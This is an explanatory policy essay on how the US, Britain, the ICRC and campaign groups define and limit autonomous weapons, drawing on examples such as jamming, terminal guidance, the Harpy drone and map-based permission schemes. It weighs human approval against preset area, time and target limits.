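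A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, provided an operator decides what to engage. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a given type is autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific target group.

This boundary is hard to apply once targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may attack some that were never in the formation, and it is unclear whether the original selection covers the search. The directive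 addresses a related problem with missiles that lock on after launch by counting them as semi-autonomous if the users' procedures maximise the probability that only selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area its users intend and, if it can't, will break off or request further input. They also check that the design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target.

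The exemptions depend on what the weapon is for and whether someone supervises it. The examples below show how the rules would apply if no earlier approval covers the weapon.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile attacks a radar that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A supervised gun stops a sudden or mass missile attack on a crewed ship or occupied base | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
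| A supervised weapon defends deployed drones against enemy equipment | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A jammer selects enemy equipment and disrupts it without lethal or physical force | Autonomous | No |
| A supervised gun selects people attacking a base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised aircraft hunts supply lorries | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| An aircraft hunts the same lorries without supervision | Autonomous | Yes |

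Both exemptions require supervision and allow only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The exemption for ships and bases covers only local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption for protecting drones is looser because it does not mention local defence or urgency. An armed aircraft that destroys a radar before the radar can direct missiles at a nearby drone is arguably defending that drone, so a mission that began as an attack could fall under the exemption. It is unclear whether Pentagon lawyers would accept this reading, but the wording does not clearly exclude it.

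The intended use also matters more than what the machine could do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone that Anduril makes and has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on whether to engage. If the drone is intended to be used only that way, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Commanders who later wanted to remove the approval step would need permission.

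### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive requires every weapon it covers, supervised or not, to allow its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise that judgment before the weapon finds any target. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. A commander who checks an area for civilians and activates a weapon there for ten minutes might meet the standard without seeing what the weapon hits.

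The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is sensible in a policy that has to cover both a ship's gun and a bomber, but it also makes it hard to show that a particular weapon fails to meet the standard.

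CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive does not contain it either. Yet in June 2026 a defence official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The claim fits the directive only if deploying a weapon counts as being in the loop, as it does in James Baker's very broad use of the phrase. The directive does not oblige commanders to require approval of each attack, though they may well do so in practice, as the Air Force has promised to do for its CCA jets.

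American policy also does not ban weapons that nobody supervises. Its text shows only that offensive, fully autonomous weapons need senior approval, and the Congressional Research Service states outright that the policy does not prohibit them. According to Just Security, a natural reading is that the American military does not currently authorise any such weapons, but the text does not support that broader conclusion.

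Much therefore depends on how strictly officials conduct the review, which outsiders can hardly judge. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. A recent law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within thirty days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress may thus learn about a waiver only after the weapon is in use. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last.

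### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The 2023 text is the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), offers some clues to what an update would contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for "controllable" systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is close to having a human on the loop. It does not require anyone to approve an attack in advance, and the corrective action could come after the first wrong strike.

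In a June letter about the planned update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. Gallego also warned that an enemy might trigger incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily. Supervision could help against such manipulation if the operator had another source of information, but an operator who saw only the manipulated sensor's picture would have no reason to intervene.

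Congress may put the present standard into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the standard harder for a future defence secretary to drop. But the bill does not explain what human judgment would involve, NOTUS reports, so it would leave open whether a veto is enough.

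### From a ship to an aircraft over land

Defending a ship is the easier case partly because an incoming missile is easy to recognise from how it moves. Few harmless objects fly just above the sea at 300 metres a second towards a warship. A lorry on a road behaves much the same whether it carries shells or flour, so an aircraft hunting supply lorries has to rely on appearance and location, which can both mislead. A missile also has nobody aboard, whereas "materiel" includes crewed aircraft and occupied lorries, so people may still die if a weapon limited to equipment picks the wrong object.

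The surroundings also differ. On the open sea there may be no civilians for miles, and the crew knows the area from being there and can follow the few ships and aircraft nearby. An aircraft searching a hundred kilometres of road passes farms, bus stops and towns, and its supervisor may know little about any of them. Defending a base beside a city falls somewhere between these cases. The incoming rocket is still easy to recognise, but debris or a stray interceptor can land on someone's house.

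A ship's crew can also switch on automatic fire when an attack is likely and switch it off soon afterwards. The supervisor has a reason to stay alert, and is aboard with a direct connection to the weapon. A hunting aircraft may search for hours while linked to its supervisor by a radio signal that the enemy is trying to jam. If the aircraft holds fire whenever the link fails, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the signal; otherwise, the aircraft can go on to attack with no one able to intervene.

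The directive's definition of supervision also fits a gun better than an attack drone. An operator who can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" may be able to stop a malfunctioning Phalanx gun after one burst. A drone that dives into the wrong lorry does all its damage at once, so the operator has to notice the error before the strike.

Finally, an attacker usually has more time than a defender. A ship must respond to an incoming missile at once, but an aircraft can often circle, look again or come back the next day. Hunting lorries therefore demands much more certainty than defending a ship. If, to use invented figures, letting a lorry escape does 1 unit of harm and hitting a bus does 30, firing by default does less harm than holding fire only when the chance of a mistake is below about 3 per cent.

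### The case for extending supervision to attack

Supporters of using supervised weapons in attack can argue that the supervisor of an attack might have a more useful veto than the supervisor of a ship's gun, because there could be more time to use it. A Phalanx operator may have only seconds to intervene, but a hunting aircraft could show its supervisor each target a full minute before striking, with live video and a map of nearby buildings.

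But a minute is also long enough to ask for approval. If the supervisor has time to examine the target, the aircraft can wait for approval, so that it never attacks just because the supervisor didn't respond. If there is too little time to examine the target, a veto offers little protection. The argument from speed is strong for a ship defending itself, but it does not by itself justify replacing approval with a veto in attacks.

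Supporters may answer that there are too few people to approve every attack. If drones find fifty vehicles and a person spends twenty seconds on each, approval takes about seventeen minutes. Software could flag the five doubtful cases, which the supervisor could examine in under two minutes while the other attacks go ahead. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the software flagging its own mistakes. If it labels a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, it will not flag the bus. And if the other forty-five vehicles are already on the screen, the person could approve those attacks together with one more command, so a human would still authorise them.

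A veto has a clearer advantage when targets appear one after another and too briefly for anyone to respond. Suppose bombers are crossing a defended area and several mobile radars switch on for a few seconds each to direct missiles at them. Waiting for approval could mean losing a bomber and its crew. Although the bombers are attacking, protecting them poses much the same problem as defending a ship with its gun. A weapon can also identify a radar from its signal far more reliably than it can identify a lorry's cargo from a camera image.

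Even so, the signal does not show what is next to the radar. Supporters could propose limiting the weapon to a short period and an area that people have recently checked for civilians, and making it hold fire if it loses contact. These limits would recreate many of the conditions that make defending a ship easier. But if the radars are on for only a few seconds, the supervisor can do little about any single strike, so the safety of people nearby depends mainly on how well people chose the limits beforehand.

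## The view that setting the area, time and type of target is enough

Some officers and writers go further than those who would let a supervised weapon fire unless someone objects. They argue that if nobody can judge each strike in time, the human decision that matters is made before launch, when people set where the weapon may search, for how long and for what. They would let it attack within those limits without further approval. In the mobile radar example, a commander would mark out a valley, allow forty minutes and name a model of radar, and the drone would attack the first truck that matched.

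### What jamming does to a rule that needs an operator

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that its receiver cannot pick out the operator's signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, which favours a jammer near the target. Suppose the operator's one-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a ten-watt jammer is 500 metres from it. The jammer has ten times the power and is twenty times closer, so with similar antennas and a clear path, its noise is 4,000 times as strong at the drone as the operator's signal. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce the jammer's advantage, but the link still tends to fail as the drone nears its target, which is when an operator would be approving the attack.

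CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the communications link the critical weakness shared by today's uncrewed systems, because most of them crash or drift off course without it. Jamming, hills and distance can all cut the link.

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving every attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator who can give each decision enough attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming inside the belt routinely cuts operators off from their drones. Where the links still work, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

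If an army requires live approval for each strike, the enemy can disable its drones by jamming their radio link with a cheap transmitter. The army may then shell the road to stop the enemy's vehicles, and a shell already in flight will land even if an ambulance has arrived. A drone that attacks only objects resembling armoured vehicles, within a small area, may well be more discriminating than artillery. This is the best argument for the view, but it depends on whether artillery is the realistic alternative. Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so their operators can watch the target until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but where such drones can do the job, the comparison with artillery is irrelevant.

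Carey's claim that the approval requirement is "effectively dead" goes too far. Carey accepts that fibre-optic drones escape jamming and that approval remains possible where there is little jamming. According to CSIS, a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

### Harpy and other weapons that find their own targets

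Armed forces have used weapons that search for targets within set limits for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, the anti-radar drone mentioned earlier, in the 1980s. An attack goes roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the crew load a search area and the radar signals the drone should attack.
2. The drone leaves a canister on a truck, flies to the area and circles.
3. Its receiver picks up radar signals and compares them with the stored ones.
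4. If one matches, the drone dives on the source. If the radar switches off, the drone can break off and resume its search.
5. If it finds nothing before its fuel runs low, it destroys itself.

The Harpy needs no link to an operator and can search for more than two hours. An anti-radar missile fired from an aircraft usually flies for a few minutes towards a radar that the crew have already detected and roughly located. The Harpy's crew may launch it when they only suspect that a radar will appear.

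Finding targets with a camera is much harder for a drone than detecting a radar's signal, because a farm lorry can look like an army lorry and a man carrying a pipe can look like a soldier. Ukraine's Saker Scout looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

A weapon's surroundings matter as much as its sensor. Brimstone, a British missile designed to stop columns of tanks, can use its own radar to find vehicles in an area the aircrew have set. That suited a battlefield with many armoured vehicles and no civilians. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to control the attack, so in 2008 the Royal Air Force adopted a version that could also follow a laser pointed at the chosen target. The missile could still find vehicles as well as before,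 but commanders could no longer be sure that a vehicle in the area belonged to the enemy.

### What a drone can do when the link fails

People may lose the choice of target when a drone loses its link, depending on what the drone does next. Its makers or users decide that response before launch.

| Response | What the drone does | Who chooses what it hits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back or lands at a set place | It hits nothing | The enemy can stop any attack by jamming |
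| Wait | Circles, or climbs to regain the link | The operator, if the link returns | The battery runs down and the enemy may shoot it down |
| Finish | Steers into the object an operator has already marked | The operator | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Search | Attacks something that fits a description | The software | Nobody has judged the particular object |

A drone can combine these, for example by waiting a minute and then returning. A commander who is told only that a drone "works without a link" does not know whether it will finish an attack or start a new one.

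Finishing an attack relies on terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. With a camera it works like this:

1. The operator flies the drone until the target appears on the video, then marks it, typically by placing a box around it.
2. The software records the pattern inside the box and looks for the closest match in each new frame, near where the object was last.
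3. It measures how far the object is from the drone's line of flight and steers to correct the difference.
4. The link drops. The camera, computer and controls are all on board, so the steering continues.
5. The drone strikes the object.

Ukrainian units use a drone called Bumblebee that can continue in this way after losing all contact, according to Charter97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Developers and soldiers say drones of this kind have flown thousands of combat sorties, including strikes on warehouses, equipment and positions that ordinary drones could not reach.

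Carey notes that the operator's involvement often ends while the drone is still hundreds of metres from its target. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes twenty seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for someone to walk thirty metres and reach the target. This is a real loss of control, but artillery crews accept the same loss whenever they fire, and the drone operator has still looked at a particular truck and decided to destroy it.

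The drone may still hit a different truck. At 500 metres, a truck six metres long fills only about 14 pixels of an image 640 pixels wide, if the camera takes in 30 degrees. Software can follow a shape that small but could hardly tell it from a similar truck. If smoke hides the truck for two seconds while it is driving at 15 metres a second, it will be within 30 metres of where it disappeared, and the drone can safely resume the chase if nothing else is that close. After half a minute the truck could be anywhere within 450 metres, perhaps among several others. Software that then picks the best match is searching for a new target, even if its makers call the feature tracking.

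When a drone searches for a type of target, people give up the choice of the individual target at the outset. The commander has decided that trucks of a certain kind in a certain valley may be attacked, but which crew dies depends on who drives into view. To an observer, this can look the same as terminal guidance, because video of the final dive does not show whether a person or software marked the truck. For example, the Financial Times says Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike autonomously, but that the level of human involvement is unclear.

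Choosing a particular target does not always prevent a drone from hitting a different one either. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times of a theory in the Latvian military that the drones, sent against a Russian oil facility, locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming. If the theory is right, software directed the drones to a facility that resembled the one people had chosen but was in another country. A limit on where the drones could attack would have prevented this only if they could still determine their location.

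### Moving the human decision to the map

Carey accepts that software will choose individual targets and looks for earlier decisions for which people could be held responsible. They would have to make these decisions deliberately, on the record and with adequate information. Carey proposes two: which program a weapon runs, and where and when the program may run.

A program in this sense is the full set of instructions the weapon has before it fires, including the classes of target it may engage, the rules it applies and how much it may decide alone. Captains of Aegis warships already choose programs when they set the rules for automatic fire. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that commanders assign weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist, and that a log record who set them. The machine would then choose attacks according to the weights.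 The weights could look more precise than they are, because a commander cannot easily foresee which extra strikes would result from lowering the weight on nearby buildings from 0.7 to 0.6.

For a fast-moving drone, Carey thinks choosing a program is not enough. A single flight might take it over a village where people live, then over friendly troops and then over empty ground that the enemy holds. A program cautious enough for the village would waste the drone over the empty ground, and jamming may prevent anyone from sending it a new one. Commanders would therefore divide the whole operating area into cells and bind themselves to a set of rules:

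1. Every cell has a risk class, which depends on the civilians and friendly forces in it.
2. The risk class sets a ceiling on autonomy. In an empty cell, a weapon certified for the task may find and attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only weapons with a higher certificate may do so, and all others need direct human control.
3. Each permission starts and ends at a stated time.
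4. Users load the map before launch, and the drone changes its program when it crosses a line or when its clock reaches a set time.
5. When a permission expires or the drone crosses a boundary, it can drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission.

Armies already mark maps with kill boxes, where aircraft may attack during a set period, and no-fire areas, where they may not. Carey would add a level of autonomy to such markings. In the radar example, the drone might be allowed to attack by itself on a bare ridge between 2:00 and 2:40 a.m. but need a person's approval over the village below. If the truck drove into the village while the link was down, the drone would have to let it go. The enemy would presumably learn to park in villages, but that may happen under any rule that protects them.

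The lines on the map can work under jamming because the drone carries a clock and inertial sensors, which estimate its position by adding up its movements. The estimate gets worse with time, so Carey would refuse permission in any cell where the possible error in the drone's position was too great. This could rule out a lot of ground. If the error grows by one kilometre an hour, after eighteen minutes the drone may be 300 metres from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside a cell one kilometre square, it would have to keep 300 metres from every edge, which leaves it 16 per cent of the cell.

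Investigators would use the records to assign blame, because every boundary would have an author, a rating, a time stamp and an expiry. After a wrong strike, they would ask whether the cell's risk class was correct when someone drew the cell, whether the weapon was honestly certified and whether the military need justified the permission. Depending on the answers, the fault would presumably lie with the staff who assessed the ground, the people who tested the weapon or the commander who activated the cell. Carey considers this more honest than blaming an operator who had seconds to approve a machine's suggestion, which amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

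But investigators might find nothing wrong at any stage. Suppose staff correctly class a cell as empty at 2:00, a family drives into it at 2:15, and the drone mistakes their van for a radar truck, an error within the rate its certificate allows. Everyone has followed the rules, and nobody decided to attack the van. Carey could reply that the commander accepted this risk by activating the cell. That is a form of responsibility, but accepting an error rate is not the same as choosing a target, and it may not be enough for criminal liability.

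Keeping the scheme current also takes a lot of work. An area 20 kilometres by 20 contains 400 cells of one square kilometre, and checking each for one minute every hour would occupy seven people without a break. Using cells five kilometres across would leave only sixteen to check, but in farmland most would contain somebody's house. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by software, provided people still make the decisions. But an officer who signs hundreds of these cells an hour would be presenting the machine's judgment as a human one, which Carey objects to. Large cells that people can review slowly make sense mainly where the ground is simple, such as a depopulated strip along a front that has hardly moved for months.

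### How large an area, and how long a search

The chance that a drone will encounter something harmless it could mistake for its target grows with both the area and the length of its search. Suppose such objects turn up at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. A search of A square kilometres lasting T hours will encounter rAT of them on average, and if they arrive independently, the chance of encountering at least one is 1 − e^(−rAT). If r is 0.01, an invented figure, the chance is about one in 600 for a ten-minute search of one square kilometre and 86 per cent for a two-hour search of a hundred square kilometres. The drone will not attack every such object, but the larger search gives it, on average, 1,200 times as many opportunities for a mistake.

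No single maximum would suit every place, because r varies so much from place to place. Searching a hundred square kilometres of winter sea may be safer than searching one street. A better limit is how long the commander's knowledge of the area stays accurate. If the nearest civilian traffic is 10 kilometres away and travels at 50 kilometres an hour, an area that was empty when a surveillance drone passed over may contain a civilian car twelve minutes later. A camera-guided drone that searches for longer than that depends on luck to avoid hitting civilians, unless someone is watching the roads and can still recall it. By this standard, a two-hour search is far too long in most inhabited areas. The objection applies less to the Harpy, because passing cars do not emit signals like those of the radars it targets, but a car may still be beside the radar when the Harpy dives.

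An order can also become wrong without a vehicle crossing a line, for example if the radar's crew surrenders, friendly troops capture the truck, or a ceasefire begins. A pilot or a live operator could respond to these changes, but a drone out of contact will still attack the truck if it matches the target type. Short permissions help because an order that has become wrong will at least expire soon.

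The information may also be wrong before launch. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe allegations that a US strike on a school during the war in Iran relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target and the people overseeing it missed the error. Human approval evidently did not prevent that strike, but a map based on the same data could do more damage, because every drone that entered the cell would be wrongly permitted to attack. Fifty drones with the same faulty target profile can likewise make the same mistake fifty times. Commanders should therefore limit the number of attacks as well as the area and time, so that someone checks the first results before more attacks go ahead.

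### Britain reconsiders its rule

In late May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British defence ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that it must also be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required", because adversaries would not care about keeping one there. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) linked the report to a wider debate in NATO about relaxing such limits.

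The existing British rule is looser than these reports suggest. A 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It therefore allows weapons to select targets, and a commander who sets an area, a time and a type of target is certainly involved. In 2024 Britain told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it defined them as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under that definition, even a drone that picks its own targets might not count as fully autonomous.

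Carns could therefore insist that the remarks were consistent with current policy, and add that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". The campaign group Drone Wars, in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, calls the wording so vague that it is meaningless. That is a little harsh, since the rule would presumably forbid sending a drone into a city with no limits, but the rule leaves unclear whether marking out an area on a map is enough. Lawyers who spoke to the Financial Times knew of no British commitment that explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing people could put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility and civilian protection.

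The government has apparently not announced any change to the rule since then. In February, before Carns spoke, it began a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous military systems. Its *Defence Investment Plan*, published at the end of June, gives a new Uncrewed Systems Centre a lead role in this work and promises policy frameworks on the responsible use of AI. The plan also gives £100 million over four years to a taskforce whose jobs include developing swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

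Britain then changed its prime minister once and its defence secretary twice. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in August that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September, as Cole and Wilkinson recount. In October an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists discussions at the United Nations, in NATO and elsewhere, but no new rule. On 30 November Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. Supporters of preset limits could agree with him, because they regard the limits as control. Britain has so far committed money to these weapons and formed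 partnerships to develop them, but has not publicly decided how much of the choice of target a person must make.

### What rivals will do

Carns wants the option on the grounds that adversaries will not hold back, which is partly a factual claim. CSIS judges that Russia's V2U comes closest to a drone that can plan its route, find a target and strike it alone, but that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does all three. It also says Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements are consistent only if a drone can count as fully autonomous without planning its entire mission. Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that such a drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Russia has therefore probably dropped some limits, but it is harder to tell how many of its drones choose targets or how much it gains when they do.

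Even if the claim is true, other countries should not necessarily do the same. Dropping a limit makes military sense if the benefit of destroying more enemy equipment outweighs the harm from more mistakes, which include hitting one's own troops. A rival's behaviour matters only if it changes that benefit or harm. For example, it might make defeat more likely, so that destroying each additional target matters more. But a drone that too often mistakes buses for troop carriers will keep doing so whatever Russia permits.

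The argument also confuses working under jamming with operating without limits. A country whose rival jams its drones has a good reason to adopt terminal guidance, and perhaps to let drones search for radars over empty ground. Neither requires letting drones hunt for lorries near a town. If the rival gains an advantage by ignoring civilians, matching its navigation and tracking software will not remove that advantage. But copying its disregard for civilians may not help much either, because an army that holds fire beside hospitals loses few targets unless the enemy often hides there.

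CSIS argues more carefully, warning that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. It recommends that the United States start experimenting now in its own training and exercises. An air force can measure on a test range how often a drone loses track of the right truck, and have the weapon ready if it is needed, without first using it where civilians live. Exercises will not reproduce everything a determined enemy does, so Russia would keep some of its lead in experience. That is a reason to test harder and to begin with weapons that complete attacks chosen by people.

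Governments that use each other's plans to justify their own can also create the race they fear. If Britain relaxes its rule because Russia might do so, Russian officers can cite Britain as a reason to relax theirs, and both sides lose any chance of keeping a limit they would prefer. This argument is weak when an enemy has already abandoned the limit, but much stronger among countries still deciding whether to keep it.

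Loosening the rules also carries risks for one's own side. A senior US special operations officer, quoted by Semafor, urged troops to make sure AI directs violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". If the Latvian military's theory is right, the drones that locked on to the wrong oil facility in May struck a NATO member that supports Ukraine.

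## The view that some decisions must never be given to a machine

A commander can order a drone to attack a type of target within a set area and time. If the target is any radar of one model, the commander accepts that people near the radar may die, but if it is any armed man, the commander has sent a machine to find people and kill them. Humanitarian organisations, campaigners and many governments want to forbid the second kind of order, and some would do so however well the machine performed.

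People who hold this view make two claims. The first is that machines cannot yet choose targets well enough, for example because they mistake farmers for fighters. Better sensors and software could solve this problem. The second is that machines should not choose whom to kill even if they could do it well. In a 2013 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked whether letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill would still be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. If so, neither technical improvements nor evidence that the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers could justify using them.

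Supporters of a ban often mix the two claims. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, argues in *The machines must not choose who dies* that a decision to end a life requires a conscience, which is a moral claim. But Owuamanam also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which, on this account, states banned because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. That comparison supports banning unpredictable weapons, but not a machine that reliably kills only the soldiers its user expected it to kill.

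### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked governments for binding rules on autonomous weapons. It proposes two bans, and limits on all other autonomous weapons. It does not want to ban them all, as its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains.

One proposed ban would cover weapons whose workings and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC likens using such a weapon to firing blind, because a commander who does not know what will set it off cannot direct it at a military target or limit the damage. The ICRC's examples are weapons that incorporate machine learning, especially if they can change how they work after launch, and some swarms, in which drones reacting to one another may behave in ways nobody planned.

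How much this would ban depends on how strictly "explain" is read. Most software that recognises vehicles in camera images uses machine learning. Before launch, engineers can stop it from learning further and measure how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. A user could then predict the error rate, but probably couldn't explain a particular error. Read strictly, the ban would cover nearly every camera-guided drone that picks its own targets. The UN experts' draft text of summer 2026 based its ban on whether users can anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and dealt with explainability in a separate requirement.

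The other ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The UN draft contained no such ban, so the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding one. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any with a target profile that represents people. Governments meeting in Geneva that November did not agree to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. On 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a ban on weapons that target people.

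All other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. For a drone that searches for the mobile radar, the limits might work like this:

| What the ICRC would limit | What it might mean for the radar attack |
|---|---|
| Type of target | The drone may attack a military radar, but not an ordinary lorry that happens to carry military supplies |
| Area and duration | It searches one valley for a set time |
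| Scale | It may make one attack, or another number fixed in advance |
| Situation | No civilians or civilian objects are present, which rules out a village or a hospital yard |
| Supervision | As far as feasible, someone can watch and switch it off in time; otherwise it must be able to destroy or disable itself |

The ICRC's proposed limit on targets would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The law of war also allows attacks on ordinary objects while they serve a military purpose, such as a hotel that houses troops. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking these because their status can change before the strike. For example, a bus that carried soldiers may be carrying schoolchildren a few hours later. The limit would also rule out letting drones find and attack supply lorries, since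 many armies use the same lorries as civilians.

The ICRC's position is less strict than its language about life-and-death decisions might suggest. It would not require a person to approve each attack, and it would require that someone be able to stop an attack only where that is feasible. An anti-radar drone searching an empty ridge for half an hour could comply. For attacks on military equipment, the ICRC is fairly close to the view that setting the area, time and type of target is enough, though it insists on tighter limits than many who hold that view would accept.

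### Why attacking people is different from attacking objects

The ICRC treats human targets differently from objects mainly because a person's legal status can change within seconds. Nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered, is unconscious or is too badly wounded to defend themselves. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

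It is even harder for a machine to judge whether a civilian may be attacked, because the answer can depend on the person's motive. According to the ICRC, someone who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps their protection, but someone who does it to help the enemy loses it for as long as they take part. The two may make exactly the same movements. A submarine is easier to judge because it is still a military object when the weapon reaches it, and it does not sound or look much like a merchant ship.

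Weapons that recognise people would also be easier to misuse outside war. A government could turn them on demonstrators, whereas a drone that homes in on radar signals would be useless for that. Such weapons already existed in 2013, when Heyns described Samsung sentry robots on the border between North and South Korea that detected people with infrared sensors. Humans operated the robots, which also had an "automatic mode".

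Older treaties also treat weapons used against people differently from weapons used against objects. States banned landmines set off by a person and lasers designed to blind people, but not landmines meant for vehicles or lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC notes that these bans have not held back similar weapons for use against objects. That should make its proposal easier for armed forces to accept, since the ICRC says they already use autonomous weapons mostly against objects.

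Most of these reasons rest on the claim that machines cannot choose well enough, so they would weaken if software learned to recognise surrender reliably. One reason would not weaken, which is that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who will set it off, so nobody can judge that person's status beforehand. The ICRC reads the law as requiring people to make this judgement themselves, however accurate the machine. It also makes a separate moral argument that handing over such decisions diminishes the moral agency of those who use the weapon and the dignity of those it is used against.

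### Where Stop Killer Robots differs

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons from targeting people. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that it would accept nothing less than a move to negotiations that year.

The coalition differs from the ICRC mainly in how it would judge other weapons. The ICRC asks whether users can predict and limit what a weapon does, while the coalition asks whether people keep "meaningful human control", a standard with no agreed definition. Human Rights Watch (2021), which helped found the coalition, proposed a general duty to keep such control over the use of force. It also proposed banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and requiring governments to ensure that nobody uses other autonomous weapons without it.

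Suppose a drone reliably attacks only one model of radar, and a commander sends it to search a hundred square kilometres for two hours. The drone itself would pass the ICRC's test of predictability, so the argument would be about whether the area was too large and the search too long. Under the campaign's standard, the commander would also have to show meaningful control over the attack, and could fail to do so even if the drone worked perfectly.

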